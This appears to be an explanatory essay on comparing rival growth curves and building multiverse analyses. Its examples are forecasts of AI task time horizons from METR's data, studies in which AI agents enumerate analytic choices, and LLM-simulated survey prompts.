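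The forecasters kept the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it a probability above 45%. One reason is the argument about infinite horizons in METR's paper. The other is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. An AI that improves at these should improve on many kinds of long tasks at once, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. Both arguments concern very long horizons, so they give weaker support for a speed-up at horizons of minutes or hours. The forecasters' own intuition was that the speed-up would become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months.

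The measured trend doesn't rule out mildly superexponential growth. Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to the 110 minutes that METR's paper gives for o3, which is 11.7 doublings in 74 months. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last, which is the forecasters' revised median, the doubling time at the end would be about 109 days, within the 89 to 131 days METR found for recent years. Such a curve would have passed 8.6 minutes in December 2023, a month after the GPT-4 version with that horizon came out. An exponential through the same end points would have passed it in May 2023. The GPT-4 result is slight evidence for the superexponential, but one AI isn't enough to settle which curve is right.

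A steeper superexponential curve, shown in a graph on the *AI 2027* website, did worse. It put the 80% horizon at about four hours at the end of 2025, as a commenter in tdo's thread noted. METR's figure for an AI from that time, probably Opus 4.5, was 42 minutes, according to Kwa's comment on the February reanalysis. The forecasters told titotal that the graph was a rough illustration rather than an output of the model. The error is therefore evidence against that curve, in which each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, but not against milder superexponential curves.

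titotal's most general objection was that many curves fit METR's data. Two superexponentials with three parameters each matched the measurements almost equally well, yet one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. The forecasters accepted this point and said it would have suited their own blog. They replied that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defence of publishing such a model, but it gives readers no reason to prefer one of the curves that fit.

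### Which curves are left?

By December 2026, the evidence on software tasks supported these verdicts:

| Curve for the time horizon | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of minutes every year | Ruled out for 2019–2025 and for 2024–2026 | GPT-4 was far below it, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were far above it |
| S-curve with a turning point in June 2025 | Ruled out by early 2026 | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 passed its ceiling |
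| Hyperbola reaching infinity by November 2026 | Ruled out | The longest horizons were about a working week |
| One exponential since 2019, doubling every seven months | Doubtful after 2024 | Epoch AI's tests favour faster recent growth |
| Exponential that sped up once, around 2024 | Open | Close to Epoch AI's best curve |
| Superexponential with slowly shrinking doubling times | Open | Fits about as well as an exponential |
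| S-curve with a much higher ceiling | Open | Nearly exponential so far |

The seven-month exponential is doubtful but not ruled out, because long horizons are hard to measure. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that this long-run trend would give a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Faisal reported a horizon of a working week in November, about twice as long, but METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the previous task suite.

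A curve in which exponential growth sped up once also leaves open what happens next. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing power.

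A year of new data barely separates an exponential from a mild superexponential. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the horizon doubled three times, from about five hours to about 40. With an initial doubling time of 131 days, an exponential takes 393 days to double three times, and a superexponential whose doubling time shrinks by 8% with each doubling takes 362. That one-month gap is far too small to detect when the 95% interval for a single AI can run from 5 to 66 hours. By mid-2030, however, the exponential would give a horizon of about 14 working years and the superexponential an infinite one.

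The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so a straight line on METR's chart would bend on a chart of task difficulty, with slow progress in that stretch and faster progress afterwards. The claim that growth is exponential is about human working time, and the same AIs could be accelerating on another measure.

An S-curve can't be ruled out until the horizon gets close to its ceiling. If the ceiling were 400 hours, or ten working weeks, the growth rate at a horizon of 40 hours would be only 10% lower than at the start, and the doubling time would have risen from 110 days to 122. METR's estimates of the recent doubling time vary by more than that depending on the starting year chosen.

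## How can a study test a wider range of models?

Most people who fitted growth curves to METR's data chose their curves after seeing the data. They also chose the rival models and how to score them. Several remedies involve researchers giving up some of these choices or trying many more options at once.

### Registering the rivals

Researchers can register a comparison before they see the data by publishing the list of rival models, how they will fit each one, and the measure they will use to judge them. They then can't quietly drop a rival that does well, or switch from logarithms to minutes because their preferred model does better in minutes. Epoch AI did part of this by choosing its main measure in advance.

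A registered list of models can still leave out a plausible one. The toy researchers could have registered a straight line and an exponential, kept to their plan and announced exponential growth. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) suggests registering a whole multiverse instead of a single analysis, as Simonsohn and colleagues also suggest. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends a registered report, in which experts review the plan before the researchers run it. The experts would mainly remove indefensible options, but they could also ask for a missing one, such as the S-curve.

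Registration works best on data that don't exist yet. Anyone can look up METR's published horizons, so an analyst who registers a comparison on them may already know which curve fits best.

### Letting critics choose

A list of models is more likely to include strong rivals if someone who believes in them helps to write it. In an *adversarial collaboration*, an approach that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, supporters of competing theories design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. In a model comparison, each side would fit its own curve, so neither could complain that its model was badly tuned. For example, the exponential and the S-curve with a ceiling of 200 barely differ up to time 5, so their defenders could agree to measure again at time 7, where the exponential predicts 109 and the S-curve predicts 81.

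Critics usually get involved after a study is published. For instance, Twenge and colleagues ran their own specifications on the teenage screen-time surveys after Orben and Przybylski had published their analysis. By then, both sides knew how each choice would affect the result.

An experiment with AI agents shows how far results can diverge when analysts hold opposing beliefs and have no agreed test. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposite beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report. The two camps got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap grew as they explored, and grew again when they chose what to report. When two agents with opposite beliefs saw almost the same negative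 estimate, one took it as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. For 31 of 40 sampled final reports, most of the expert reviewers found no major error.

The two camps together explored more models than either would have alone, which is the reason to invite critics. But adversaries don't explore alternatives to the modeling choices they agree on, or propose models that neither side supports.

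### Why averaging can't repair a bad list

Averaging or stacking models avoids relying on a single one, but a blend of false models can fit the data very well and still forecast badly.

Suppose the toy quantity follows the S-curve with a ceiling of 200, but the analyst has listed only the straight line and the exponential. The blend that best fits the six values is 92% exponential and 8% line. (Stacking would set the weights on held-back values, but using all six keeps the arithmetic short.) The two models' errors partly cancel, because the line is too high and the exponential too low at times 3 and 4, and the reverse is true at time 5. The blend's loss is 0.18, compared with 0.75 for the exponential alone and 0.37 for the true curve. But its forecast for time 10 is about 750, while the true value is 169.

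A blend that is 16% exponential would reach 169 at time 10, but its loss on the measured values would be about 55, so no sensible procedure would choose it.

If the analyst lists the S-curve and the exponential instead, the best blend is 78% S-curve and forecasts about 310. That is closer, but the S-curve alone forecasts 169 and the exponential 812, and readers would learn more from seeing those two forecasts separately.

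### Searching a space that has no grid

A multiverse analysis crosses a list of options, which is awkward when a setting can take any value. The learning rate of a neural network is one example. In 2022, Bell and colleagues replaced the grid with a *surrogate*, a statistical model that estimates the results of analyses nobody has run. The analyst chooses a range for each setting and a result to measure, and then:

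1. runs a first batch of settings spread across the whole space;
2. fits a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method that estimates the result at every untried setting and how uncertain that estimate is;
3. runs the next batch where new results would most reduce the total uncertainty;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the question is settled, for example whether two settings interact.

Ordinary tuning would use most of its runs on settings close to the best-scoring ones found so far. In a small demonstration, Bell and colleagues tuned two settings of a classifier, once for the best score and once with their own method. Tuning for the best score suggested a single good region, while their method showed that this region was part of a long plateau of equally good settings.

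In their first full case study, Bell and colleagues examined a dispute over Adam, a popular training method. An earlier paper had reported that a simpler method, SGD with momentum, gave better accuracy. They compared the two methods at 96 combinations of the learning rate and ε, a small constant in Adam's formula. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates and Adam did better at low ones. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation. The constant ε hardly mattered, although two earlier replications had found that tuning it removed SGD's advantage.

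The limits of the search may explain the conflict. Adam divides each step by √v + ε, where v tracks the size of recent squared gradients. If ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every step by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum. Bell and colleagues searched ε only up to 0.0001, which may be too small to make Adam behave this way. They acknowledge that the search space is itself a choice, but argue that a range is easier to defend than a handful of points.

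Analysts also use surrogates to work out which fork matters most, but this can go wrong. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression to each of two well-known multiverses. The regression explained 82% of the variation in the fertility results but only 49% in the hurricane results. Their alternative, DECIDE, compares specifications that differ in a single choice and summarises the differences. It is easy to apply by hand to the 12 toy forecasts. With the range as the measure, changing only the curve moves the forecast by 594 on average, changing only the data by 31, and changing only the fitting method by 8.

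DECIDE needs results for a listed grid, so it can't replace Bell's method for continuous settings.

### Multiverses built by AI agents

Someone still has to list the options, and AI agents can now do this cheaply. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026) used agents to build multiverses for ten papers from a leading management journal. One agent reproduced the published estimates. A second read the data and code and listed every plausible option, including ones it suspected were wrong, which came to 138 to 266 options per paper. A third, which had not helped write the list, rated each option and chose the significance test before any results existed. A fourth ran the surviving combinations, and a fifth checked the fourth agent's code. The median cost was $56 per paper.

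The agents proposed 1,857 options and rejected 281 as invalid. The final grids contained 1,755 estimates. A specification supports the published result if its estimate has the same sign and p is below 0.05. The last column of the table shows the results of repeating the whole process with an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's.

| Paper | Same sign | Same sign and significant | Same, OpenAI model | Important fork |
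|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% | Which controls to include |
| B | 72% | 9% | 30% | Level of clustering |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% | Level of clustering |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | 0% | Significance test |
| E | 22% | 0% | 0% | Comparison group |
| F, main result | 100% | 67% | not run | Functional form |
| G | 95% | 17% | 6% | Data cleaning and clustering |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% | Significance test |
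| I | 64% | 10% | 46% | Control for earlier trends |
| J | 93% | 47% | 0% | Check for effects before treatment |

Only two papers had a main result that held in more than half of the specifications. The estimates usually kept their sign but lost statistical significance, and clustering was a common reason. If a policy applies to whole regions, thousands of people in a few regions provide only a few independent comparisons, and the test has to allow for that. In Paper C, allowing for clustering raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.150, although the estimate itself was robust.

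Paper E had a deeper problem, because its published estimate came entirely from comparing newly treated groups with groups that had already received the treatment. Without those comparisons, 78% of the estimates had the opposite sign from the published one.

A high survival rate can also mislead. In Paper J, 91 specifications supported the published result, but 90 of them also found an "effect" before the treatment. Five of the ten papers made an explicit claim of robustness that their own data contradicted. One of them claimed that clustering at the right level made no difference, but doing so made every headline result statistically insignificant.

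These rates don't describe the journal as a whole, because Gao and Xiao didn't draw all ten papers at random. The 0.05 threshold also puts small studies at a disadvantage. Each grid varied only four to eight decisions and held most of the others fixed, though the agents had found as many as 28 in one paper.

The two companies' models reached the same overall reading on six papers. They agreed on the validity of 66% of the options they had both proposed. On Papers A, D and H they disagreed about the significance test, which each had chosen before seeing any estimates. Registering the test in advance would therefore have stopped either model from switching tests later, but wouldn't have settled which test was right. On Paper I, the OpenAI model never proposed controlling for a trend that existed before the treatment, so the published result looked much stronger.

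### Do AI analysts share blind spots?

A pilot for the same study suggests that agents running similar models can all miss the same approach. Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude models, the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. The agents disagreed in ways that human analysts would recognise. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. But all 150 estimated the trends with ordinary least squares. In the human study that the pilot copied, 58% of teams had worked with relative changes instead, which no agent tried. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this. Still, a Good–Turing estimate from the 150 agents would have put the unseen share of approaches at zero.

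Running more copies of one AI model adds little variety. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one family of measures, while every agent running Claude Opus used another. Of 35 OpenAI agents, 34 measured volume by counting shares, so their estimates agreed closely. Written reviews from other agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. Showing the agents five top-rated reports narrowed it sharply, mostly because the agents copied the reports.

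In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses on three data sets. They found that the conclusions also depended on the AI model and the persona it was told to adopt, even among runs that passed an audit.

Shared blind spots complicate another proposal, the *m-value* of Miao and colleagues. The m-value is the probability that another set of analysis choices would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents sample many sets of choices. In an immigration study by human researchers, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the distribution of the agents' results. The researchers may have picked striking results, but they may also have used reasonable methods that the agents never tried.

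Gao and Xiao recommend pooling proposals from several companies' models, which would have added the trend control missing in Paper I. Human proposals would help with methods that all the models overlook. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that a longer list still needs pruning. Hullman worries about "comprehensive tests of whether results align with questionable heuristics at scale".

### Prompts as forks

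When a language model supplies the data, the prompt is part of the specification. Some social scientists ask language models to answer surveys as if they were people with particular backgrounds. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, by Crainic, Yee and Koh, lists 2,592 combinations of model, persona, question framing, temperature and other settings. It uses 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 American election survey.

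On the three questions, the gap between simulated supporters of the two parties went in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variation in answers, and the choice of model explained 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. A study that tried many models with only one framing would therefore have missed the main source of variation on gun control.

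Although the prompts agreed on direction, most of them exaggerated the gap between the parties. On the well-posed questions, the simulated gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the real one. Adding more prompts can't reveal an error that most prompts share. Crainic and colleagues found it by comparing the simulated answers with those of real voters, and *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* also checks 252 configurations against human data.

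### Models that fail to run

Studies leave out some rival models because the software can't fit them. Linde and colleagues built multiverses of 144, 324 and 960 specifications for three published studies in computational social science. In the first, every estimate agreed with the published finding that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. In the second, which looked at friendships in school classes, the finding that helpful children have more friends was significant in all but five of the 324 specifications, but the finding that children befriend those about as helpful as themselves was significant in only 47.

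The third study used language models and other classifiers to label politicians' statements, and most results had the same direction as the published ones. But one language model left more than half of the text unlabelled in every specification. It failed more often for some political parties than others, so dropping the unlabelled statements could bias a comparison between parties. Failures like these are also common outside social science. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), at least one of the four models failed to fit in about a third of 3,072 specifications, and only six specifications matched the original study on all four outcomes.

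Published papers rarely mention such failures, so readers can't tell whether a missing rival crashed, lost or never occurred to anyone.

### A reporting template

Linde and colleagues want authors to state which analytic paths they excluded, and Gao and Xiao suggest that authors list the important alternatives they considered but didn't use, with a brief reason. For a model comparison, a short table can do this. It should list the rivals the researchers considered, which ones they ran, how they fitted each one, and why they left out the rest. For the toy data, it might look like this:

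| Rival considered | How fitted, or why not run | Loss | Forecast, time 7 | Forecast, time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Slope and intercept tuned | 80.7 | 33 | 48 |
| Exponential (favourite) | Growth rate tuned, start fixed at 1 | 0.70 | 108 | 800 |
| Cubic | All four coefficients tuned | 0.16 | 75 | 224 |
| S-curve | Growth rate and ceiling tuned, start fixed at 1 | 0.04 | 77 | 153 |
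| S-curve, ceiling 400 | Growth rate tuned, start fixed at 1 | 0.26 | 92 | 279 |
| Exponential that slows once | Both growth rates tuned, start fixed at 1, break at time 3 chosen after seeing the data | 0.001 | 98 | 642 |
| Hyperbola | Not run: growth per step fell from 2-fold to 1.87-fold | | | |
| S-curve that stays exponential up to half its ceiling | Not run: six early values can't determine the ceiling | | | |

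(Some forecasts differ slightly from earlier ones because every growth rate here is tuned.)

None of the earlier toy comparisons included the exponential that slows once. This model doubles at each step until time 3 and then grows 1.87-fold per step, which matches all six values almost perfectly. It has by far the lowest loss in the table, and its forecast for time 10 is about four times the S-curve's. Its fit deserves some suspicion because the break was chosen to suit the data, as noted in the table. The reason for skipping the hyperbola is weaker than it looks, since the slowdown covers only two steps and could be measurement error, but a reader who disagrees with leaving it out knows which model to run.

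The researchers could register the predictions in the time 7 column before taking another measurement. A measurement accurate to within 1 would distinguish every pair of fitted curves except the cubic and the tuned S-curve, which predict 75 and 77.
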